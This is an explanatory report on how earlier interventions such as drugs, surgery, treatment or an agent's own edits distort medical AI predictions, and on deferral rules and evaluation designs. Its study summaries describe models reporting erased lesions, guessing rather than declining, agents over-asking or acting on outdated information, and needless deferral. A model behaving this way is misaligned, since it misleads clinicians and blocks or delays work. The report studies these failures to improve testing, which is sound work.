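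### Watching only untreated patients

A simpler option is to monitor only patients who received standard care, because the extra treatment can't have changed their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* shows that this can work even if doctors use information missing from the records, as long as the resulting bias stays constant.

Suppose that among patients for whom a model predicts a 30% risk, the true risk without extra treatment is also 30%. Doctors treat the patients who look unwell, so only 22% of the untreated patients have the outcome, eight points below the group's true risk. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 32% and the gap is still eight points, the true risk has risen to 40% and the model is underestimating it.

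But the gap may well change. If doctors begin to distrust the model, they may rely more on their own observations just as the model starts to fail. In the paper's worst simulated case, where both happened at once, the chance of detecting the failure fell by 30%.

Trusting the model too much can slow detection. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the model became inaccurate mainly for high-risk patients, monitoring took much longer to detect the change, because few of those patients remained untreated. The paper suggests randomly withholding recommendations in such situations, where that is ethical.

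The researchers also applied their method to real records, using a model that predicts nausea after surgery. When the model was fixed, the chart raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic. A continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. In simulations, retraining sometimes repaired a model before there was enough evidence to trigger an alarm, so the absence of an alarm doesn't mean nothing changed.

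### Matching the check to the alteration

The right check depends on what changed the data and how much harm an undetected change could do. The options below need the fewest resources of those likely to be adequate.

| What changed the data | Cheapest adequate check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A drug that changes a reading | Medication record, plus a question to the patient | Forgotten doses, and recorded drugs that the patient never took |
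| A visible implant or tube | A detector for that device, tested locally | Other devices, and devices that staff have since removed |
| A scar or missing organ | Surgical history, then an earlier scan | Unrecorded operations that took place before both scans |
| An unknown alteration to a scan | A general detector of unusual inputs | Alterations that resemble the training data |
| An agent's own edit | Reading the current state again | Changes in places the agent doesn't check |
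| Treatment that prevents the predicted outcome | Adjustment for recorded treatments | Unrecorded reasons for treatment, and patients whom doctors always treat |
| A new model's effect on outcomes | Staged introduction, in random order | Changes after the last site has started |
| An established model's effect on outcomes | Randomly hiding some scores, where ethical | Small effects, and habits that doctors have already learned from the model |
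| A model's effect on which cases arrive | Alternating predictions, where errors are harmless | Weak effects, and changes in outcomes for the same cases |

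## When should a system answer, ask, wait or hand the case to a person?

A system that detects an intervention still has to decide what to do next. In the invented fever clinic, a patient with a normal temperature is much more likely to be infected if they took a fever reducer. A system that doesn't know whether they did can ask, wait or hand the case to a person instead of guessing.

| Response | When it is the best choice | Example |
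|---|---|---|
| Answer, with the intervention stated as a condition | The reader probably knows the history | "4.3% if the patient took no fever reducer, 21.3% if they did" |
| Ask for the history | Someone can supply it quickly, and it could change the decision | Asking the patient about the drug |
| Compare with a baseline | An earlier reading shows the same alteration, and the alteration is stable | A breast scar that looks the same as it did two years ago |
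| Wait and measure again | The intervention's effect will fade before the delay does much harm | A second temperature reading once the drug has worn off, or a confirmation scan for glioblastoma |
| Hand the case over | A person has information or skill that the system lacks | A surgeon who knows what packing is still in the skull |
| Decline | Nobody could answer from these data | A bright area on an ordinary CT scan after stroke treatment, which could be blood or dye |

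A system can defer in stages, such as by asking about the drug first and calling a doctor only if the patient can't remember. A conditional answer usually takes the least effort, but it leaves the reader to supply the missing fact. That works for a nurse with the medication chart, but not for an automatic alarm that needs a single number. When a system declines to answer, it can still name a test that would resolve the question, such as the type of CT that distinguishes blood from dye.

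### A cost rule for deferral

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should refuse to classify a case. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the goal in Chow's model is to minimise the expected loss. For a diagnosis, let p be the probability of disease. The system compares three costs:

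- Answering "absent" costs p × the cost of a miss.
- Answering "present" costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm.
- Deferring has a fixed cost, such as a doctor's time.

The system chooses the cheapest, so it defers when both answers would cost more than deferral.

Suppose a missed infection counts as a loss of 20, unnecessary treatment as 5, and a doctor's assessment as 3. Answering "absent" has the lowest expected loss if the probability of infection is below 3/20, or 15%. Answering "present" has the lowest if the probability is above 1 − 3/5, or 40%. Between 15% and 40%, the system should call the doctor. This range shrinks as the loss assigned to an assessment rises, and disappears if that loss is 4 or more. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the rule reduces to a single confidence threshold. With a loss of 10 for any mistake and 1 for deferral, the system should answer only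 when it is at least 90% sure.

### The probability must be right for treated patients

The rule's reliability depends on how accurate p is. The table applies the same costs to patients with a normal temperature at a clinic where half of all patients take the drug.

| What the system knows | p | Cost of "absent" | Cost of "present" | Cost of deferral | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient took nothing | 4.3% | 0.9 | 4.8 | 3 | "Absent" |
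| Patient took the drug | 21.3% | 4.3 | 3.9 | 3 | Deferral |
| Neither | 13.6% | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3 | "Absent" |

Without the history, the system answers "absent" for everyone. Its estimate of 13.6% is correct on average, but for patients who took the drug, answering leads to a loss of 4.3 units, compared with 3 for a doctor's assessment. The rule doesn't make the system defer these cases because its estimate is the same for them as for everyone else.

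The same arithmetic gives the value of asking whether a patient took the drug. About 55% of the patients with a normal temperature did, and learning this saves about 1.3 units for each of them. Learning that the others did not take it leaves the system's answer unchanged. Asking everyone is therefore worthwhile if the burden of asking is less than about 0.7 units per patient. Asking has no value if the clinic would do the same thing whatever the reply.

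Chow also showed that developers can calculate the error rate from how the number of rejected cases changes with the threshold. They don't need the true diagnoses, because a model's probabilities imply how often it will be wrong. But the calculated error rate is reliable only if those probabilities are accurate. If the clinic's model were used at a hospital where nine in ten patients take the drug, it would predict 136 infections among every 1,000 patients with a normal temperature, when there would actually be 199.

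*Multiple Reject Thresholds* proves that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on satellite and aerial images. Class thresholds would not be enough here, because the error in the probabilities depends on the patient's treatment.

Suppose a clinic wants to act on any mammogram with at least a 10% chance of cancer. In the Johns Hopkins data, an elevated score meant a 13.6% chance in the reference group but a 5.5% chance after breast surgery. A clinic that acts on every elevated score would therefore break its own policy for the surgery group. It could fix this by converting scores into probabilities separately for each group and keeping the 10% threshold for both.

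Getting enough data to do so is difficult. Only 9 of the 165 elevated scores after surgery belonged to patients with cancer, so the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 3% to 10%. This is fairly good evidence that these patients fall below the threshold, but a hospital with a tenth as many patients would have almost no evidence either way.

### Predicting whether a person would do better

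Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every deferral. But doctors make mistakes too, and some cases are harder for them than others. A method called learning to defer also models the person's accuracy. It hands over a case only if the expected loss from the person's mistakes, plus a penalty for using their time, is lower than the expected loss from the model's mistakes.

Suppose a wrong reading of a head scan costs 10 units and a radiologist's time costs 0.5.

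| Scan | Model's error rate | Radiologist's error rate | Cost if the model answers | Cost if the radiologist answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier surgery | 8% | 5% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Earlier surgery, radiologist has the history | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Earlier surgery, radiologist lacks the history | 20% | 18% | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The radiologist is more accurate than the system on all three kinds of scan, but handing the case over is worthwhile only for the second. For the third, finding the surgical history would help more than choosing between the system and the radiologist, because both are poorly informed without it.

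*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the method to Madras and colleagues, who presented it in 2018 as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and AI. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag developed a way to jointly train the model and the part that routes cases. Given enough data, this training is guaranteed to approach the best combination.

Training a router requires cases with a known diagnosis, the model's answer and a person's answer. For altered data, the person's answer should come from someone who had as much of the patient's history as the hospital's doctors will have. If the readers in the training data had complete records and the hospital's doctors don't, the router will send the doctors too many postoperative scans.

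The accuracy of human experts can also vary over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem and cites research which found that radiologists detect less after a long workday. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis leaves out such changes. It also warns that deferral can lead to over-reliance on imperfect experts, error rates that differ between subgroups, and unclear accountability when a person and a model share a decision.

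### Clinical tests

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) describe *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* as the first study to test learning to defer on real medical images with human readings. They used Collab-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays that were each read by several people. Their router could accept the model's answer, send the X-ray to a person, or send it to a person along with the model's output.

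This router performed better than one with only the first two options. It also outperformed the model alone, people alone, and people who always saw the model's output. Its advantage over that last group may come partly from hiding the output when it would have misled the reader, or it may come instead from letting the model handle some cases by itself. The study used existing readings, so it can't show how doctors would perform if a router sent them only selected cases.

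The strongest clinical evidence comes from a simpler system. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, used Transpara's risk scores to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. According to the cardiologist Eric Topol's summary, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading, and the false positive rate was 1.4% in both arms. Two years later, the AI arm had 12% fewer interval cancers (cancers diagnosed between screening rounds). The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, goes further by investigating whether Transpara can identify mammograms that nobody needs to read, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by the tool's maker, ScreenPoint Medical.

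In a system like MASAI's, a scar that raises the score only wastes a second radiologist's time. An alteration that lowers the score is more dangerous because the mammogram then gets less attention, and under AITIC's approach it might get none.

Good results in one workflow may not carry over to another. Allegretto's *AI-mammography leads to no significant benefits in single-reader study* reports that Ambinder and colleagues found no significant change with AI in cancer detection or in how often radiologists called patients back at Johns Hopkins, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes a study of more than 30,000 mammograms at the University of California, Los Angeles. The AI tool in that study was about as reliable as radiologists when it judged a mammogram to be negative, but it raised more false alarms, especially among intermediate scores. This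 favours accepting the tool's negative results and handing the rest to radiologists.

### The cost of deferring too often

A cautious hospital might ignore the tool's score whenever a patient has had breast surgery or has a biopsy clip. At Johns Hopkins, this rule would have left 5,140 of 24,427 mammograms (21%) to be read without the tool. The radiologists there read every mammogram anyway, so they would lose only the tool's advice. A programme that relies on the tool to save reading time would need another reader for a fifth of its mammograms.

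Much of this deferral would bring little benefit. In the Johns Hopkins study, about 2,660 of the 5,140 mammograms had a low score, and 4 of those patients (0.15%) had cancer. In the reference group, 13 of about 12,330 patients with a low score (0.11%) had cancer. A low score therefore seems nearly as reassuring after surgery as without it, although with only four cancers the true rate could be more than twice the observed 0.15%. If the hospital deferred only the intermediate and elevated scores after surgery, it would defer 10% of all mammograms instead of 21%.

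Handing a case to a person also helps less if that person lacks the history. Many scan requests leave out parts of the patient's history, so a radiologist may have no more information about an old operation than the software. The system should pass on any history it has, along with the reason it deferred, such as "possible surgical packing, no operation on record".

A person may also accept the AI's answer without checking it properly, which researchers call automation bias. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes a system intended to reduce this by showing radiologists how reliable the AI's reading of each mammogram is. It had a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. Fewer than 1% of the Johns Hopkins patients had cancer, so calling every mammogram there negative would be right more than 99% of the time. The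 new system's 94.6% is lower than that, so its test data probably contained far more cancers than ordinary screening would. Neither of the system's figures measures whether radiologists became less likely to follow a wrong answer.

Hiding the AI's answer until the radiologist has formed a first opinion would keep the answer from influencing that opinion. The patient's history could still lead to mistakes, as when radiologists dismissed real bleeding because the patient had just had surgery.

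### Excluding patients on the product's label

A manufacturer can make this decision before anyone uses the product. In the United States, a medical device's labelling describes the patients the device is intended for. If the manufacturer excludes people who have had surgery, it has decided to leave all of their cases to a person.

This is sensible if there is too little evidence to estimate p for these patients. The warning about drains in the user guide for Zhao and colleagues' pneumothorax model serves a similar purpose.

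An exclusion works only if the hospital can identify the excluded patients and block their results. Software that runs automatically on every head scan, for example, will also run on postoperative ones. If the Johns Hopkins records had missed one in ten patients with altered breasts, about 514 mammograms would have received a score despite an exclusion.

Once enough data exist, a label that gives a separate PPV for patients who have had surgery may be better than one that excludes them, because radiologists could then use the score without overestimating the risk. This conditional answer still depends on the radiologist knowing about the surgery.

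### How often do current models decline to answer?

A general-purpose model can defer only if it recognises that it might be wrong. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer. This guess rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

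Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The rate can also change quickly within one company's models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

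A low guess rate doesn't by itself make a model the best choice, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The test's main score appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, since that formula matches the published figures for both Gemini models. If so, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 48, answered about 65% of questions correctly. The last column of the table shows the result if a wrong answer subtracts ten times as much as a right answer adds.

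| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Published score | Score if a wrong answer costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 27 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | −108 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest published score, and Gemini 4 Argon is best if mistakes do serious harm. Chow's rule also implies that the best choice depends on how much harm a mistake does, because the right amount of deferral depends on that harm.

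Declining an obscure factual question is also easier in one respect than deferring on altered data, because a model may have some sign that it doesn't know a fact, whereas an altered scan can look familiar. Mayer and colleagues tested vision-language models on rare anatomy, and the models seldom answered "unsure", even for images they usually got wrong.

### When should an agent stop to ask?

An AI agent can often find out what happened without asking anyone. Suppose an agent finds that a setting it changed in a file yesterday has returned to its old value. Its edit may have failed, or a colleague may have reversed it on purpose. The agent should first look for a log of changes to the file. If there isn't one, it has to choose between changing the setting again and asking.

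If overwriting a colleague's deliberate change would waste an hour of work and a question takes five minutes of someone's time, asking saves time on average when the chance that a colleague made the change is above 5/60, or about 8%. At a 1% chance, asking would waste more time than it saved.

Developers can train agents to make this judgement better. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask for missing information and tested on IN3, a set of vague and complete instructions. The agent asked a question about 85.6% of the vague instructions and chose correctly whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions. Since the overall figure is lower, the agent must have asked unnecessarily about more than 16% of the complete instructions. *CLEAT* also reports that methods with similar rates of asking could differ substantially in how often they chose correctly.

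A system can respond acceptably to a vague request without asking a question. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' behaviour into three categories: asking a question, stating an assumption and continuing, and showing no sign of noticing the problem. Stating an assumption is a form of conditional answer. It works well for a written report, which the user can correct, but poorly for deleting a database.

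These results may not carry over to altered environments. An agent can see that a vague instruction leaves something out, but a request can look complete if the agent relies on outdated information about its environment, as in Xu and colleagues' tests of outdated experience.

The timing of a question matters too. An agent that asks everything at the start can't learn about a change that happens halfway through, while one that waits until it meets a problem may already have done something it can't undo. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks for long tasks didn't vary the timing of questions. HiL-Bench, one of the benchmarks it describes, penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to raise a problem that needed a person. The paper also cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues (2025) that, in general, an agent must keep asking for help at a steady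 rate or risk catastrophe. An agent whose mistakes could be irreversible may therefore have to ask some questions that turn out to be unnecessary.

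## How should behaviour in these cases be tested?

An average score on a typical test set can hide how a system handles earlier interventions, because altered cases are usually a small part of the data. Suppose 5% of the scans in a test set are postoperative. One tool is right on 95% of ordinary scans but only 60% of postoperative ones, so its overall accuracy is 93.3%. Another is right on 92.5% of ordinary scans and 90% of postoperative ones, so its overall accuracy is 92.4%. The first tool scores higher overall, although it makes four times as many mistakes on postoperative scans.

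Researchers can report results for altered cases separately, as some of the mammography and chest-drain studies did. But patients who have had surgery also differ from others in age and health, so a lower score on these cases may have another cause. Correct answers can also mislead, because a model that always answers "yes" when asked whether a colonoscopy image shows a polyp will be right on every image that has one. More informative tests change one thing at a time and check whether the answer changes when it should.

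### Erasing the disease from an image

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, built from 507 cases in five public collections covering colonoscopy, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. In 219 of the cases, an expert had outlined a lesion. The other 288 were unedited images without a lesion. For each case with a lesion, the researchers used software to fill in the lesion with something resembling the surrounding tissue. As a control, they made a separate edit that filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. They then asked a model the same yes-or-no question about the original image and both edited ones.

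The main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG). A model counts as denying a finding if it answers "absent" or refers the case to someone else.

ESG = share of erased images where the model denies the finding − share of control-edited images where it denies the finding

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0. So does a model that answers "absent" whenever it notices editing, because it treats both edits alike.

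The researchers tested nine commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models were right on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images that still had a lesion, but they reported a lesion on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images where it was gone. The table shows results for four of these models, along with MedScope-4B, a small model that the researchers trained on edited images, and Qwen3.5-4B, the model they started from.

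| | Right on images with a lesion | Reported an erased lesion | Reported a finding on unedited lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 75.8% | 42.0% | 19.4% | 0.338 |
| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

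Accuracy on images with a lesion would not have revealed these differences. GPT-6 Astra was slightly more accurate than Gemini 4 Argon on those images, but reported far more erased lesions.

When the researchers replaced 183 of the images with plain grey ones, none of the commercial models reported a finding, and all of them returned a request for a better image. The question alone therefore didn't cause the false reports. Something in the erased images must have prompted them, such as the organ, an instrument or a remnant of the lesion. With a cautionary prompt, worked examples or more reasoning, the three models tested still reported 37% to 66% of erased lesions.

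### Were the lesions really gone?

If the software left part of a lesion behind, a model that reported it may have been right. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist checked 36 of the erased images, each in their own specialty, without knowing which images had been edited. They judged 20 free of the finding but still saw it in the other 16. The nine commercial models reported the finding on 64.6% of those 16 images, so remnants probably explain some of the reports. But the models also reported it on 43.3% of the 20 images judged free of it (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%), while MedScope-4B reported it on one of the 20.

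This is reasonable evidence that the problem is real, but it depends on 20 images and one specialist for each type of scan. The gastroenterologist is also an author of the paper. The specialists reported a finding on 5 of 36 unedited images that were supposed to have none, so either they or the original labels were sometimes wrong. The wording of the questions also matters, because about half asked only whether there was an abnormality, and "yes" could be correct if the image showed one other than the erased lesion. When the question named the lesion, the commercial models reported 37.7% to 53.5% of the erased lesions.

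### Why success on edited images may not carry over

MedScope-4B's low rate of false reports doesn't come mainly from spotting edits. An early version denied 86.7% of lesions after the researchers erased them, but only 7.0% after they pasted them back. A version trained on erasures alone denied 43.2% of intact lesions after a harmless edit with unfamiliar software, and adding control edits to its training reduced this to 16.0%.

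The researchers then tested MedScope-4B on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames. Both frames in a pair came from the same patient's video, but only one showed a polyp. The model reported no polyp in 86.4% of the frames without one and 62.1% of the frames with one, a gap of 24.3 percentage points. Qwen3.5-4B had the same gap, so the training gave no advantage. Gemini 4 Argon's gap was 46.6 points.

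On another set of unedited images, MedScope-4B missed the pneumothorax in all 100 X-rays that showed one. Few of its early training questions had mentioned pneumothorax, and the correct answer to 80% of those was "absent", which may have taught it to give that answer by default. A later version, with unedited colonoscopy frames and chest X-rays added to its training data, did better. Its gap was 0.612 on colonoscopy pairs from a hospital that had supplied no training data, compared with 0.422 for MedScope-4B and 0.526 for Gemini 4 Argon. Its lead over Gemini could be due to chance.

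A convincing test of how a model interprets scans after surgery needs real scans of the same patients before and after an operation. Simulated postoperative scans would be easy to create by erasing a kidney or drawing a scar, but a model could learn to handle those without getting better at real ones. Real surgery also moves nearby tissue and leaves clips, fluid and swelling.

Real pairs also have a weakness, because patients age and their diseases progress between scans. A comparison group scanned twice with no operation in between can help correct for this. If accuracy drops from 90% to 78% in patients who had surgery and from 90% to 87% in the comparison group, surgery probably accounts for about nine of the twelve percentage points.

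Edited images are still useful for narrower questions, such as whether a mammography tool would flag a treated breast even without the cancer.

### Scoring a prediction as if treatment had been withheld

Nobody can erase a treatment from a patient's past. To test a prediction of what would happen without treatment, researchers have to estimate the outcomes of people who were in fact treated. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, cite a review of 13 studies on such predictions, none of which had assessed their performance. To test predictions of untreated risk, they adapt inverse probability weighting to treatments that can start at any time:

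1. Follow each patient until they start the treatment, then drop them from the analysis.
2. At each point in time, estimate how likely each remaining patient was to have stayed untreated, given their medical history so far.
3. Weight each remaining patient by the inverse of that probability.
4. Compare the predictions with the weighted outcomes.

Suppose 100 patients join a transplant waiting list, 50 of them very ill. Six months later, with everyone still alive, 25 of the very ill patients receive a transplant. Within three years, 15 of the other 25 very ill patients die, as do 5 of the 50 less ill patients. So 20 of the 75 untreated patients died, or 27%. But transplants removed half of the very ill patients from the untreated group, so each one who remained should count twice, which gives 35 deaths per 100 patients. A model that correctly predicted an average untreated risk of 35% would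 seem to overestimate the risk if researchers compared its prediction with the 27%.

Keogh and van Geloven applied the method to records of 43,190 people on the US waiting list for liver transplants. They predicted each person's risk of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one, and both figures were close to the weighted outcomes. The model ranked pairs of patients correctly 74.9% of the time by their risk without a transplant, but only 56.1% of the time by their risk after one. A single accuracy figure for all patients would have hidden this difference, which matters to a doctor deciding who should receive an organ.

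Like other uses of weighting, the method assumes that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. The researchers deliberately broke this or another assumption in simulations, and in 58 of 64 comparisons the method was still less biased than looking only at untreated patients. The method can't work if a fixed rule determines who is treated. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that many hospitals give extra help to everyone whose score on the LACE index, a measure of readmission risk, is above 10. Those hospitals have no untreated high-risk patients to give extra weight to.

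One solution is to pause the extra help for a while, but the hospital may have a whole team providing it. Another is to run a randomised trial. Chen and colleagues used one in which a Michigan hospital randomly chose which of 1,518 discharged patients would receive a check-in phone call. Outcomes in the group without calls show how accurate a prediction is when nobody intervenes.

The researchers also use data from the patients who received calls. They estimate each of these patients' risk of readmission without a call, based on the patients who were not called. A patient with a 30% risk then counts as 0.3 of a readmitted patient and 0.7 of one who stayed out of hospital. They combine this with a second estimate that corrects the recorded outcomes for the effect of the calls. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model predicted readmission better than LACE. Using both groups reduced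 the number of patients needed from over 1,000 to about 200, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The gain depends on how good the risk estimates are, and may be smaller elsewhere.

### Why an accurate model may not help patients

In the Michigan trial, the group without calls shows which model is more accurate, and comparing the groups shows whether calls prevent readmissions. Neither result directly shows whether patients would do better if the hospital switched models. To test that, the hospital could randomly assign each patient to the old model or the new one, use the assigned model to decide who gets a call, and compare readmissions.

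Tests should measure more than the model's accuracy, because the outcome also depends on how many patients staff reach. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would be readmitted without a phone call, and a call prevents a quarter of those readmissions. If staff reach only half of the flagged patients, they prevent five readmissions. With a better model that flags 100 patients of whom 48 would be readmitted, they would prevent six. Keeping the old model and reaching everyone it flags would prevent ten.

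*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) therefore recommends specifying how a model will be used before estimating its effect. It compares care without a model to four ways of using one. The four ways differ in whether clinicians follow the model's recommendations strictly or modify them, and in whether the hospital can carry out every treatment they choose. A trial of one way may not predict the results of another.

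Trials are expensive, and developers may replace a model before its trial ends. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses an earlier trial to estimate a range for the effect of a new model. It assumes that patients would do at least as well with a correct prediction from the new model as with a wrong one from an older model. This is plausible for many diagnoses, but it could fail for self-fulfilling predictions, such as a forecast of death that leads doctors to withdraw life support.

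A hospital that can't run a trial could compare patients just above and just below the score at which treatment starts, who should be nearly alike. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this approach to models that change during use. Updates can help by moving patients with similar risks from one side of the threshold to the other. But they also let one patient's outcome affect the next patient's treatment, which complicates the analysis. The comparison also requires that nobody adjusts a patient's data to get them over the threshold.

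### Testing feedback loops

An A/B test compares two recommender systems by randomly assigning each user to one of them. But if both systems train on everyone's clicks, each also learns from clicks on the other's recommendations. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error in the comparison symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). They found signs of it in an experiment that introduced a new algorithm in some countries and kept the old one in others. The new algorithm promoted recent content, and people in countries that kept the old one engaged more with this content if their viewing habits had overlapped more with those in the countries that switched.

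Symbiosis bias can make an A/B test favour the worse system when the two systems share data. Suppose system A always shows the item with the best record so far. Running alone, it would settle on an item with a 5% click rate and never discover one with an 8% rate. System B does the same in 90% of page views but shows random items, which average 2%, in the other 10%. It finds the better item, so its overall click rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 2%, or 7.4%. In a test with shared data, A learns about the better item from B's data and gets 8%. The company would choose A, although B does better when each runs alone.

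Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that this reversal happens in a simplified model when the worse system explores too little. If the worse system explores too much, the test still picks the better one. They suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more users. If overall performance falls as its share grows, the test has probably picked the wrong system.

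A company can also prevent the systems from learning from each other, but each method has a drawback. It could train each system only on its own users' data, but both would then have less data, and this might reduce one system's performance more than the other's. It could assign whole groups of similar users to the same system, but some influence will still cross between groups. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps the shared data and weights each record by how likely it was to come from each system, which requires good estimates of those probabilities. Any method should preserve the loop between each system and its own users, because that loop is part of what the test is meant to measure.

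Simulations avoid these problems and can cover years of use in a short time. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes them as the main way to study long-term feedback when live experiments aren't feasible. Many simulations now use language models to play the users, but it is unclear how closely these simulated users match real people.

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) compared simulated users with 67 past marketing experiments at a large online retailer. The simulation correctly predicted whether a change would raise or lower clicks 70% of the time, while always predicting a rise would have been right 57% of the time. The real effects were so small and noisy that repeating an experiment would give a result in the same direction only about 69% of the time. The simulation greatly exaggerated the size of the effects, but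 correcting it with data on customers' behaviour before each experiment reduced the squared error about 77-fold in the 16 experiments where the researchers tried this.

Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, gave simulated users daily schedules, moods and budgets. They report that settings chosen with the simulation increased real users' engagement. But both studies are mainly about how people respond to a particular set of recommendations or advertisements. A feedback loop also depends on how tastes change over months, and small errors in a simulation could build up over that time. Simulations are therefore better for choosing which systems to test than for deciding which one to deploy.

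### Changing an agent's environment

An agent's environment is software, so researchers can change it without altering anything else. Xu and colleagues did this when they compared agents with valid, outdated and no experience. Several features of their design would be useful in other tests:

- The agent gains its experience by completing an earlier task itself. If it fails, the researchers discard the attempt and let it try again, up to ten times.
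- Each change runs in both directions. If a model always assumes that priority 1 is the highest, that assumption helps in one direction and hurts in the other.
- A program checks what the service stored, so an agent's claim to have finished doesn't count as success.
- The researchers also record whether the agent looked anything up before acting and whether it checked the result.

Whether agents gain the experience themselves affects the results. Success after a change was 46% when agents had done the earlier task themselves, but 88% when the researchers wrote a history in which the agent had checked its work. The agents copied the checking along with everything else in the history. When the written history left out the checking step, success was 58%. A benchmark with tidy, invented histories could therefore make agents seem much more careful than they are.

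Peng and colleagues changed a record in the agent's memory instead of changing its environment. They count a failure as caused by memory only if the record is wrong or doesn't apply to the task, a correct record would have led to a different action, and the action taken fails the task or breaks a safety rule. This excludes mistakes the agent would have made anyway. Language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so researchers need to repeat each run to tell the effect of a record from random variation.

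### A combined test

The design below combines these methods and is not a published benchmark. It presents the same case with and without the intervention, and with and without information about the intervention. In the example, a patient without cancer has mammograms before and after breast surgery, which leaves a scar that looks suspicious. The history is the surgical record and an earlier scan of the scar, which together show that the scar is harmless. The system loses 10 points for a wrong answer, 1 for handing the case to a radiologist, and 0.2 for asking a question.

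| Version of the case | Best response | Ignores history | Uses history but never asks | Asks if history is missing | Hands over every case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery, history given | "No cancer" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Before surgery, history withheld | "No cancer" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| After surgery, history given | "No cancer" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After surgery, history available on request | Ask, then "no cancer" | 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |
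| After surgery, history lost | Ask, then hand over | 10 | 10 | 1.2 | 1 |
| **Total cost** | | **30** | **20** | **1.6** | **5** |

The system that asks has the lowest penalty, although one of its questions is unnecessary because the scan before surgery shows nothing suspicious. The system that hands over every case needed to hand over only one of the five. The system that ignores history looks perfect on the two scans from before surgery, which resemble ordinary test data.

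A system that always answered "no cancer" would lose no points here, so the test also needs matched patients who do have cancer. The same system would lose 50 points across the five versions of one of those cases. Including some false histories, such as a record of an operation that never took place, would also help show whether a system follows the text without checking the image.

Before any system takes the test, experts should decide which deferrals are necessary, using only information the system could obtain. Otherwise, a lucky guess could count as good judgement. The results should list correct answers, useful questions, necessary deferrals and needless deferrals separately, because a combined score depends on the penalties chosen. Gurram and colleagues also calculated an overall score using penalties they set themselves, but they acknowledge that it favours their model, MedScope-4B,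 because they trained it to do well on that score.

In a test for an agent, the intervention could be a change to a service it has used before, and the history could be a notice describing the change. The agent could often check the service's current state instead of asking a person. It would lose points for acting on outdated information, and fewer for stopping to ask about something it could have looked up.
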